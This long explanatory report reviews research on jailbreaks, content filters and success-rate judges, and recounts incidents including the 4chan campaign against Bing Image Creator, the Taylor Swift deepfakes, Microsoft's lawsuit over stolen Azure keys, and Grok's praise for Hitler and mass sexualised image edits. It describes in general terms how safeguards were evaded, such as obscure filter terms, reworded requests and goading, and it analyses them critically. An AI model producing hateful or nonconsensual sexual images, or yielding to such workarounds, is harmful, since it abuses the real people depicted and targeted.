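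Safety training apparently changes more than the first few words of a model's response, reorganising the inside of the model yet leaving its ability to produce abuse intact. The separation between harmful and ordinary writing was clearer in models with safety training than in those without, and in one family of models it emerged gradually during training. Removing the ability to produce abuse made models follow instructions less well and refuse more harmless questions, including some about personal finance. Retraining on harmful examples largely restored the ability, so removing it would not stop someone who can modify a downloaded model.

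### Hateful text inside an ordinary task

Most safety training concerns what the user asks for. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when a harmless request comes with harmful text. They used an unrestricted model to write harmful texts, kept 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, and had people check a sample. The texts covered ten categories but excluded child sexual abuse. The researchers then paired each text with nine everyday tasks, such as translating, polishing and summarising, and gave the combined prompts to nine models.

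Translation produced a harmful reply 51% of the time on average, more than any other task. Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave harmful replies on an average of about four of the nine tasks per text, compared with 0.18 for Llama 3. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the newest models in the test, often gave harmful replies too. Models gave substantially fewer harmful replies when told to check the material for safety first.

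Whether translating hateful text counts as a failure is debatable. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, whose international association requires them to refuse work that could harm the public. But OpenAI's rules allowed models to translate hateful posts for moderators, and refusing would protect nobody, since the post already exists.

Some of the other tasks are harder to excuse. Polishing a cruel message makes it more effective, and one task asked for new posts about an invented ethnic group on the same subject as the supplied text. A model that complies with that request creates new abuse. An average over all nine tasks mixes these cases with the more excusable ones, so it is a poor measure of how much new abuse a model would help someone write.

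### The same training, different weak points

Companies and researchers usually test one finished model and attribute the jailbreaks that work on it to its training data and safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 150 small models with one billion parameters each. For each of 25 collections of training data, they took three models whose pretraining differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the model's initial values and the order of its training data. They produced two versions of each of these 75 models by running the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They then collected 20 replies from every version to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

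The researchers then compared how often each prompt worked on the two models in various pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean the same prompts worked on both to the same relative degree. The average correlation was 0.98 when two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their safety examples. It dropped to 0.81 when the pretraining seed also changed, and to 0.78 when the training data differed as well. Which prompts worked therefore depended more on chance events in pretraining than on the choice of data, although the choice of data considerably affected how often a model failed overall.

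Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a given model was also the best on a model with a different pretraining seed in only 27% of comparisons. A company that blocks the most effective jailbreak for its current model may find that a different one works best on its next. The correlation between models was still high, at 0.81, and the prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on another trained on the same data. People who share jailbreaks online can expect many of them to work on other models, at least between small models like these.

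### What content filters catch

A content filter can catch some of what safety training misses. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran ten types of jailbreak against seven models and passed the prompts and replies through six filters. They concluded that nearly every type of attack could be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies, which tested models without filters, had probably exaggerated the danger. The study covered only text, whereas filters for image generators also examine pictures.

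The conclusion is partly right, but a real service has only one or two filters, so its protection depends on which ones it uses. For two of the attacks on GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation tool missed half of the cases, flagging neither the prompt nor the reply. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed 3% of the cases for one attack and 4% for the other. Some of these misses would have done no harm, because the count includes attempts in which GPT-4o refused or gave a useless answer.

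Catching more harmful requests also means blocking more harmless ones. Xin and colleagues measured this tradeoff with 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. None of the requests used a jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
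| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged everything, so its perfect score for detecting harm is meaningless, and its results don't support the claim that some filter catches each attack. The evidence for filters comes mainly from o3 and LlamaGuard. Using o3 took roughly 16 times as long as OpenAI's tool and cost about one cent per conversation, which is a significant expense for a service with millions of users.

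When harmful requests are rare, most of a filter's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low. Suppose pupils send 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects and ten of them are harmful. At LlamaGuard's rates, the filter would flag nine or ten of the harmful questions and about 59 of the 990 harmless ones, so roughly six flags in seven would be wrong. Everyday questions about fractions or football would trigger far fewer false flags, because the harmless requests in the study were designed to resemble harmful ones.

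The wrongly flagged requests included one for a poem about the Holocaust and the Nazi party and one for an account of how bomb technology developed. A history class has good reason to ask for either. But Xin and colleagues also counted a request for a social media thread on the most common methods of suicide as harmless, and a company with teenage users might reasonably want to block that. Some of a filter's measured error therefore comes from disagreement about what it should block.

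Filters also have trouble with the attached material described above. Chu and colleagues tested four filters and found that changing the text around a harmful passage lowered detection by at least 25 percentage points.

### Who decides that a jailbreak worked

An attack's success rate depends on which replies count as successes. Wei and colleagues read the replies themselves, but studies with tens of thousands of replies generally use software to judge them. Early programs counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless. Filters for toxic language make different mistakes. They can count an insulting reply as a success when it doesn't answer the question, and miss dangerous help that is politely worded.

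*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges of whether a jailbreak worked with human labels on two sets of replies. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful question into parts and scores how well the reply answers each. On the first set, of 400 replies, it agreed with people 92% of the time and wrongly counted about 6% of the failed attempts as successes. JailbreakBench's judge, which uses a language model to give a single overall verdict, agreed with people less often.

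The second set contained 330 replies, none of them an outright refusal, and people judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. Based on the rates Mu reports, JailbreakBench's judge counted 85. About 30 of those were replies that people had judged unsuccessful, and the judge missed about 18 that people had judged successful. These errors partly cancel out, so the judge's attack success rate is 26%, close to the 22% from human judgments. Anyone using the judge to find out which requests a model answers would be wrong much more often than that small difference suggests.

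Both sets are in English and moderate in size, and each came from researchers who had also built one of the six judges. People also disagree about borderline replies. Small differences in success rates between studies that used different judges therefore mean little. But drops like the one Qi and colleagues measured, from 42% to 3%, are much too large for judging errors to explain.

### A hundred tries

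Suppose a model refuses an abusive request 99% of the time. If each try is independent, a user who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). The chance passes 50% on the 69th try. If the developer raises the refusal rate to 99.9%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries falls to about 10%.

Real attempts are not independent, first because a refusal rate is usually an average over many requests. One model might refuse each of 100 different requests 99% of the time. Another might always answer one of them and never answer the other 99. Both refuse 99% of the time on average, but someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has a 63% chance of success with the first model and a 1% chance with the second. Real models fall somewhere between the two. In their experiment, Chang and colleagues found that the prompts that worked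 on a model were consistent enough to identify its pretraining run every time.

A single refusal reveals little about how reliably a model refuses. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models set to choose the likeliest token at every step, and all four refused every request. The researchers then traced other likely paths each reply could have taken. The average probability of reaching harmful text was about 0.4% for two of the models and 21% for a third. Chatbots normally choose their words with some randomness, so users who repeat a request could get very different results from these models. The estimates cover only the likelier continuations, over a limited length, and rely on an automatic judge to identify harmful text.

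People also learn from refusals. They reword the request or switch to another type of attack, and each new attempt may have a better chance than the last. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of chatbots. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says that investigators in those tests got past the safeguards of four major chatbots within hours.

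The calculation assumes that the user gets all 100 tries, but a company can stop them sooner. If it notices the pattern and closes the account after the tenth try, the chance of success in the example is below 10%. But someone running a downloaded model at home can keep trying for as long as they like.

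## Organised misuse of image generators and Microsoft's lawsuit

In October 2023, users of 4chan, the message board where the attack on Tay began, shared the work of finding wording that got past image generators' refusals. They used free generators, mainly Microsoft's, to make racist and antisemitic pictures.

### The 4chan campaign of 2023

Microsoft's Bing Image Creator turned typed descriptions into pictures. On 3 October 2023 Microsoft gave all Bing users free access to a more capable model inside it, OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and within two days a campaign to misuse it was under way. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* describes a 4chan thread that invited people to make "propaganda for fun" and linked to an illustrated guide to generating pictures, captioning them to look like political campaign material, and posting them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram.

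In the first days of October, 254 posts on 4chan's politics board included the tool's web address, according to Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023). The pictures included photorealistic caricatures of Jews and scenes blaming them for the 9/11 attacks. The guide advised people to make their pictures funny and easy to understand, and it soon spread to another message board and a white supremacist writer's website.

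Image Creator had two filters at the time. One screened users' descriptions, apparently by checking them against a list of words, and the other examined the picture before the user saw it. Bellingcat found that the first filter blocked the best-known Nazi terms but often missed more obscure ones. Using obscure terms to get past the filter is a crude jailbreak. Although Microsoft's policy banned content that praised or supported terrorist groups, Bellingcat also got pictures of such groups from simple descriptions, which looks more like a missing safeguard than a jailbreak.

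Microsoft told Bellingcat that some people were using the tool in ways it hadn't intended and that it was adding filters. OpenAI replied that Microsoft ran its own safeguards for DALL-E 3. The OECD incident record *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023) says Microsoft blocked prompts and improved its safeguards in response. In November, the company also announced a partnership with Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works on extremist content online.

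The campaign continued anyway. Media Matters, which monitors right-wing media, found hundreds of cases of 4chan users sharing a link to the generator. These posts had drawn more than 100,000 replies in total, many with an apparently AI-made picture attached. Users in the threads warned newcomers that certain words would eventually get them temporarily locked out, so Microsoft was evidently penalising some users. The company told The Washington Post that people who repeatedly tried to break its rules could lose access, but did not say how many had.

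By then the pictures had spread well beyond 4chan. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, found 43 of them on X, with a combined 2.2 million views between 5 October and 16 November. More than half of the posts came from accounts that paid X for verification, which also made their posts more prominent. According to the Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal, CCDH reported 66 posts as hate speech on 7 December. Days later X had removed one and limited the visibility of two. CCDH chose X because it had cut moderation, so the figures don't describe social media in general. They do show that Microsoft could do little about existing pictures by improving its filter.

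### The Taylor Swift deepfakes

In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, traced them to a 4chan community that held daily competitions to get round the filters on image generators and make sexual pictures of famous women. Participants shared tips, complimented each other's results and asked for the prompts used to make them.

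The first such picture of Swift appeared in the 4chan thread on 6 January, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). The pictures reportedly reached Telegram 11 days later and X the day after that. The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024) reports that one stayed on X for 17 hours and received more than 45 million views. X then blocked all searches for Swift's name for several days.

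Nobody has publicly established which program made the Taylor Swift pictures. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reported that people on 4chan and in a Telegram channel were using Microsoft Designer, a free image tool. Microsoft said its investigation could not confirm that Designer made the pictures, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. In CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge*, OpenAI said that nobody had made them with ChatGPT or its interface for developers. That statement could be true even if OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model made the pictures, because the model also powered Microsoft's Designer, as VentureBeat noted.

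Microsoft changed Designer within days, despite its doubts about the source. The update was meant to stop people from making explicit pictures that resembled celebrities, and SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that it included stronger filtering of text prompts. Users of the 4chan community were still asking for sexual pictures of Swift on 30 January.

Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said that the participants saw each new restriction as "just another obstacle to 'defeat'". DAN's users similarly treated every fix as a reason to write another version. A stronger filter still helps somewhat, because it takes time to defeat and deters people outside the competition, but it can't be expected to stop people who enjoy the challenge. López G. added that Swift wasn't the community's most frequent target and that anyone could become a target, including schoolchildren.

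### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they belonged to a business that sold illicit access to image generators. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

The service at issue, Azure OpenAI Service, lets approved business customers build OpenAI's models into their own products. A customer's program identifies itself with an API key, a code that works like a password. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* alleges that the group collected customers' login details exposed in public sources and used them to get into the accounts. Members allegedly altered what the services could do and resold access, along with detailed instructions for making sexual pictures of celebrities and other forbidden content.

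Microsoft divides the group into creators who wrote the software, providers who adapted and supplied it, and users who made the pictures. In an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers, someone who blamed other members alleged that one access point had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants generated "thousands of harmful images".

The theft also weakened some of Microsoft's safeguards. According to the complaint, Azure's filters check both the prompt and the output, and a separate system looks for patterns of abuse in each customer's activity. But the account belonged to a company whose key had been stolen, so banning it would have punished the victim while the thieves moved on to another key.

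On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, all accused of developing or supplying the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified a person in Illinois, but dropped its civil claims against them for the time being to avoid complicating any criminal case. It said it was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad. Microsoft still described seven defendants as unidentified users. It accused four of them of making abusive pictures of celebrities, and alleged that the other three had gained access, apparently without breaking the content rules.

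These are Microsoft's allegations, and its publications don't include an answer from any of the four men.

The court granted a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website it described as essential to the operation. These orders are meant to prevent further harm while a case proceeds, and they don't decide whether the defendants did what Microsoft alleges. After the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, people in the group's chat channels speculated about who the defendants were. Some published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers blaming one another.

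The current status of the case is unclear. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases that runs to June 2026, says the company seized the group's domains and cut off its revenue, but mentions no judgment or arrest. The same list records prison sentences in Egypt and arrests in Nigeria for other cases, so Microsoft would probably have reported a similar result here. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists no coverage after January 2025. The civil case could still have ended without either source reporting it.

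### What a lawsuit can reach

The lawsuit let Microsoft do things a filter can't, since a filter only processes prompts and images and can't identify who sent a prompt, who sold them access or where the seller hosts a website. Microsoft used its first filing to gather more information about the operation, and the court order let it take over the defendants' property. Microsoft also alleges that some of the defendants held credentials for Google's cloud and other companies' AI services, so taking a supplier offline could also protect services that Microsoft doesn't run.

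A filter can stop a picture before anyone sees it, and it works equally well wherever the user is. Microsoft sued only after the pictures existed. A court in Virginia can seize a web domain managed from Virginia, but it will have a much harder time collecting damages from someone in Iran. Neither a filter nor a court order can recall copies that people have already saved.

The law also limited whom Microsoft could sue. Its claims rest on federal laws about computer intrusion, copyright protection, trademarks and racketeering, plus Virginia law on interference with property and contracts. None of these laws is about sexual deepfakes. The celebrities pictured aren't parties to the case, and Microsoft withheld their names to protect their privacy. The 4chan users of 2023 also broke Microsoft's rules, but those who signed in with their own free accounts hadn't stolen a key, so much of this case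 wouldn't apply to them. Microsoft relied mainly on filters and account bans to deal with such users.

Microsoft calls the suit a powerful deterrent, and the quarrels in the chat channels show that it frightened people, at least briefly. But Microsoft hasn't published figures on whether the number of abusive pictures fell, and buyers who lost one supplier may have found another.

### Why pictures are harder to police than text

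Image generators fill in details the user didn't describe, such as clothing, flags and backgrounds, from what they learned in training. When Bellingcat described a scene with a cartoon character, a prisoner and an unnamed militant group, Image Creator produced something that looked like an Islamic State execution. A word filter had little to detect, because the link to a real terrorist group appeared only in the picture. Rival generators drew the same scene badly, so Image Creator's better image quality made it riskier in this case.

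Checking the finished picture helps, but a hateful picture may contain no single forbidden object. Its meaning can depend on who stands next to whom, or on a conspiracy theory that the viewer already knows. Part of the message may also be missing when the picture is checked, since the 4chan guide told people to add captions afterwards. Nudity is easier to detect because it is visible in the picture, but a filter still can't detect whether the person shown is real or has agreed.

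On 1 October 2026, after a French far-right politician posted an altered picture of a real Muslim woman without her hijab, the Guardian reported on tests in which it asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-made picture of a woman. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Grok did so, while Google's Gemini first declined, citing consent, then complied with a reworded request. OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment. The test harmed nobody because the woman didn't exist, but making the same edit to a photograph of a real woman can be harassment.

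*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tests how image generators and filters handle pictures whose harm lies in how people can use them, such as fake evidence or hateful material made to persuade. It reports that 11 generators, from companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI, refused an average of 2.45% of 669 such requests, or about 16 each. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. The requests covered ten subjects, from medical advice and fraud to hate and sexual exploitation, so the average doesn't show how often generators refuse hateful or sexual pictures specifically. Still, the low rate suggests that developers have concentrated on what a picture openly shows.

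Zhu and colleagues then ran existing safety filters on 500 pictures that people had confirmed as harmful. Given only the pictures, the filters caught between 1.6% and 44% of them. One filter, Llama Guard 4, caught 14.6% from the picture alone but 43% when also given the prompt. A service can therefore catch far more harmful pictures by checking the prompt as well, although Llama Guard 4 still missed more than half.

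A more promising method broke the judgment into smaller questions. For each type of harmful use, a general-purpose AI model checked separately whether the picture had the relevant content, whether the harm was substantial, and whether the picture's presentation supported that harm. It also looked for a context that made the picture harmless. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the method caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures, compared with 62.6% when the same model made a single judgment.

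Neither approach wrongly marked any of 200 harmless pictures, but that is a small sample. A filter that wrongly marked 1.5% of harmless pictures would still make no errors on a sample that size about one time in 20. On a service that made a million harmless pictures a day, it would mistakenly block 15,000 of them. Zhu and colleagues designed both the method and the test, so the method could do worse on pictures from elsewhere.

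### Newer image models under attack

People still swap methods, and not only on 4chan. In December 2025, *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarised a WIRED investigation into Reddit users who exchanged ways to use Google's and OpenAI's tools to turn photographs of clothed women into revealing deepfakes. The Reddit thread has since been deleted.

In June 2026 researchers at the security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent pictures. OpenAI checks both the request and the finished picture, but Malwarebytes pointed out that neither check had stopped them. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the prompt, which also worked on Grok, never explicitly asked for such content. OpenAI responded with new safeguards, according to a BBC story carried by MyJoyOnline. Mindgard had earlier got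 ChatGPT to make nude deepfakes of real people by swapping in their faces. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but the researchers said another method still worked and showed the BBC a new picture they had made with it.

OpenAI has since released a newer image model. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), dated 8 September, says the model's safeguards have the same foundations as the previous version's, with additions for new risks. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this model, so their figures can't show whether the additions work.

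### After the pictures are posted

When a picture gets past an image generator's safeguards, the next company able to act is usually a social media platform. CyberWell, an organisation that tracks antisemitism online, examined how platforms had handled 307 AI-made antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026. The posts had drawn more than 30 million views, and platforms had removed 63.5% of them, according to CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (mid-2026).

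TikTok had removed 88.2% of its posts in the sample, Meta 67%, YouTube 28.1% and X 20%. CyberWell suggests that TikTok and Meta did better because their rules address AI-made content more explicitly. That may be part of the reason, but CyberWell also notes that the sample contained an unusual amount of violent material, which platforms tend to remove more readily than other hate. The sample also had fewer posts from X than usual, which raised the overall removal rate.

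CyberWell selected and checked these posts, so they don't measure how much AI-made antisemitism exists. Nearly all (98.4%) dated from June 2025 or later. CyberWell takes this as a sign of a sharp rise, though a change in how it searched could produce the same pattern. The published summary doesn't separate posts made with jailbroken generators from those made with systems that had no relevant safeguard.

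The removal rate also doesn't measure how quickly platforms removed posts. CyberWell found that posts glorifying or inciting violence often stayed up long enough to collect hundreds of thousands or millions of views. The posts that platforms left online were mostly less explicit, relying on coded language, mockery or a label such as "satire". The 4chan guide from 2023 had similarly advised people to be funny.

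## Grok's hateful posts and sexualised images

Elon Musk's company xAI built its chatbot Grok into X (formerly Twitter), which makes much of Grok's output public. In July 2025, Grok posted messages praising Hitler. Around New Year 2026, it posted millions of sexualised pictures, including altered photographs of real women and children.

### Praise for Hitler in July 2025

X users can tag Grok in a post to ask it a question, and it usually replies with a short public post. Its answers depend partly on a system prompt, the company's standing instructions for every reply. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or taxes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. The company said it would publish the prompt and stop employees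 from changing it without review.

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had significantly improved Grok. That weekend the company added instructions for Grok not to avoid well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims and to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. Musk had been complaining that the bot was "parroting legacy media".

On 8 July, after a troll account with a Jewish surname mocked children who had died in floods in Texas, Grok replied with an antisemitic meme about such surnames. When users asked what the meme meant, Grok listed stereotypes about Jews. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that one user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to "deal with this problem". Grok named Hitler and, when asked why, described the methods of the Holocaust approvingly. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into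 recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent rape stories.

Grok stopped giving text answers in public that afternoon, and its official account said xAI was removing the posts. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

Musk first said, on 9 July, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate, which put much of the blame on users, as Microsoft had done with Tay. Two days later xAI apologised and mainly blamed its own software. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update late on 7 July had unexpectedly restored some discarded instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. Its staff experimented with the instructions and concluded that three lines were responsible. One told Grok to speak bluntly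 and not worry about offending "politically correct" people. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok go along with earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. This is an example of the competing objectives Wei and colleagues described, but here the company created the conflict. A persona prompt affects only one user's conversation, whereas xAI's instructions applied to everyone who tagged Grok on X, so a neo-Nazi could get Grok to agree just by posting something for it to match.

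The timing fits this account fairly well. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time is 6 p.m. Eastern, about when Grok began disowning its earlier posts. But the weekend's instruction about politically incorrect claims was also in force on 8 July, and xAI removed it that day. That instruction isn't among the three lines xAI blamed, and outsiders can't separate its effect from theirs. xAI also replaced the model with Grok 4 on 9 July, as already planned, which makes it even harder to tell which change ended the behaviour.

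Very little of this required a jailbreak. Engadget notes that Grok produced some of its Nazi references without any prompting. The question that led Grok to name Hitler was loaded, but it didn't use an invented character or disguised wording. The goading by neo-Nazi accounts comes closer to a jailbreak, though Grok's instructions to match their tone made the goading much more effective.

Most of the fault therefore lies in the instructions. xAI said the underlying model was not to blame, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, but the model seems partly at fault too. None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model with solid safety training should be able to follow an instruction to be blunt and engaging without endorsing genocide. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that a single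 sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. If so, a company needs to test each new sentence before millions of people use the changed system.

The decision to post Grok's replies directly to a public site also contributed to the episode. On the evening of 8 July, Grok's account said that xAI had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts it. Until then, the company evidently had no adequate check on replies before they were posted.

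xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and it published the new system prompt. Publication has some value as a warning, and The Verge had reported the weekend's changes on 7 July, a day before the worst posts. It is much less use against instructions that the company itself doesn't realise are active.

### Sexualised pictures from late December 2025

On 29 December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok. People could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the new version publicly. Many asked it to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from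 then to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

The New York Times reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models to estimate how many were sexual. One model identified images containing women, the other judged whether they were sexual, and people checked a selection of the results. The reporters estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

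CCDH, the nonprofit that had tracked the antisemitic Bing pictures on X, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. CCDH scaled this up to about three million sexualised images. With a sample that large, chance could move the share by less than one percentage point, so the gap between the two estimates must come mostly from what they counted. CCDH included men and children, and counted anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised.

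That definition is broad, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The three million must include some pictures that harmed nobody, such as those of adults who put themselves in swimsuits for a joke, so it isn't a count of victims. But even if only one in ten showed a real person who hadn't consented, that would be 300,000 pictures in 11 days.

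CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is less certain because it rests on so few images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds further uncertainty. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images were still publicly accessible on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended.

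Conger and colleagues compared these totals with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose, because the forum hosted pornographic videos and many of Grok's images were bikini pictures. But Grok's images had a much wider audience, and the person pictured could find one posted directly under her own photograph.

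### Why users needed no jailbreak

AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) describes how people could alter a stranger's photograph with a request of a few ordinary words. They did not have to disguise what they wanted, so this was mostly not jailbreaking. In the first days of January, Grok worked much like a nudify app, except that it was built into a large social network.

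On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying users, which cut the number of images considerably. On 14 January, it said that nobody, paying or not, could use that account to put real people in revealing clothing. X and xAI also blocked the feature in places where such pictures are illegal, according to Particle.news.

The second restriction only partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The rule also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could keep making sexual content in private. That moved the activity out of public view, which spares the victim some humiliation but makes the pictures harder to find, both for her and for anyone trying to count them.

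The speed of these changes is the best evidence that the original fault was a product decision. xAI didn't need new research or a retrained model to limit the feature to subscribers. It banned edits that undress real people after 16 days of such pictures, and it could have launched the editor with that ban. Safety training may also have been weak, but even a model with a 1% failure rate would have made 44,000 pictures from 4.4 million requests.

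Children could also use these features. A January 2026 assessment by Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, found that Grok's website didn't check ages and that its app relied on the age users gave when they signed up. Grok also didn't use conversations to identify teenagers. Teenagers could therefore reach its image generator and its companions for erotic role play. The assessment also found that Grok produced harmful content even with "Kids Mode" switched on.

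Within days, Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok, and authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke local laws. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, called the use of Grok for such pictures "disgusting".

### Hosted images and the states' lawsuits

In June 2026 a WIRED investigation found that Grok's platform was still hosting explicit deepfakes of well-known women. xAI took down the links WIRED had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The deepfakes were on xAI's own platform, so it could have searched for them without waiting for a journalist.

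On 23 November 2026, the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits against several of Musk's companies, including X, SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI, formerly xAI). In *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, Rankin (2026) reports that Virginia accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product" and of marketing a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. Virginia also alleges that limiting the image tools to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable".

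Some of the allegations again concern Grok's system prompt, which Virginia says told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Such a line has a reasonable purpose in a chatbot that writes text, since people often call adult women girls and a model that refused every time would be useless. It is much harder to defend in a tool that edits photographs, because if Grok wrongly treats a real girl as an adult, the result can be child sexual abuse material.

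Jailbreaks come into the case only later. According to Virginia, users openly traded prompts for getting around the limits Grok did have on sexual images, and the companies were slow to respond. Virginia also says that, unlike Grok, most major AI systems were designed so that they couldn't produce sexualised images. That overstates how well the others worked, since Reddit users got revealing deepfakes out of Google's and OpenAI's tools. But those users had to exchange workarounds to do it, while Grok's users could simply ask.

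Both states are suing under consumer protection law, so their cases depend largely on what the companies told the public. Virginia argues that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, and that X's statements in January about preventing edits of real people were false or misleading because the app and website still allowed such edits. It wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, an order against further violations, and any profits made from the violations. The total penalty would depend on how a court counts violations, since a thousand would come to $2.5 million and a million to $2.5 billion.

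SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors, real or AI-generated, is "abhorrent", and that neither such content nor explicit images of real people made without consent belong on X or in Grok. The company said it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It said it acts against accounts and notifies law enforcement when users try to break its safeguards, and that people who try to create such material should be prosecuted.

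The two sides disagree mainly about who is responsible. SpaceXSI's reply fits the people who traded jailbreaks after the restrictions, because they knew they were getting around a limit. It does not fit the first two weeks well, because Grok was doing what its editing feature allowed and posted the results itself, although the users who requested those pictures are still to blame. Virginia's evidence will also need testing, since both suits draw heavily on news reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

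### How Grok compares with other chatbots

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the most direct comparison of Grok with its rivals on hateful content. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats held between August and October 2025, after xAI's July fix. The researchers tested the models on three subjects, which they called anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist. They raised each subject in five ways, including survey questions, longer conversations and requests to summarise a document. People and AI evaluators then scored whether the model recognised a harmful or false idea and argued against it.

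Anthropic's Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok lowest, with 21. The other models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, according to Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the 'Henry Ford...'*. Grok did very well on survey questions about anti-Jewish and anti-Zionist ideas, but scored zero on five of the 15 combinations of subject and format.

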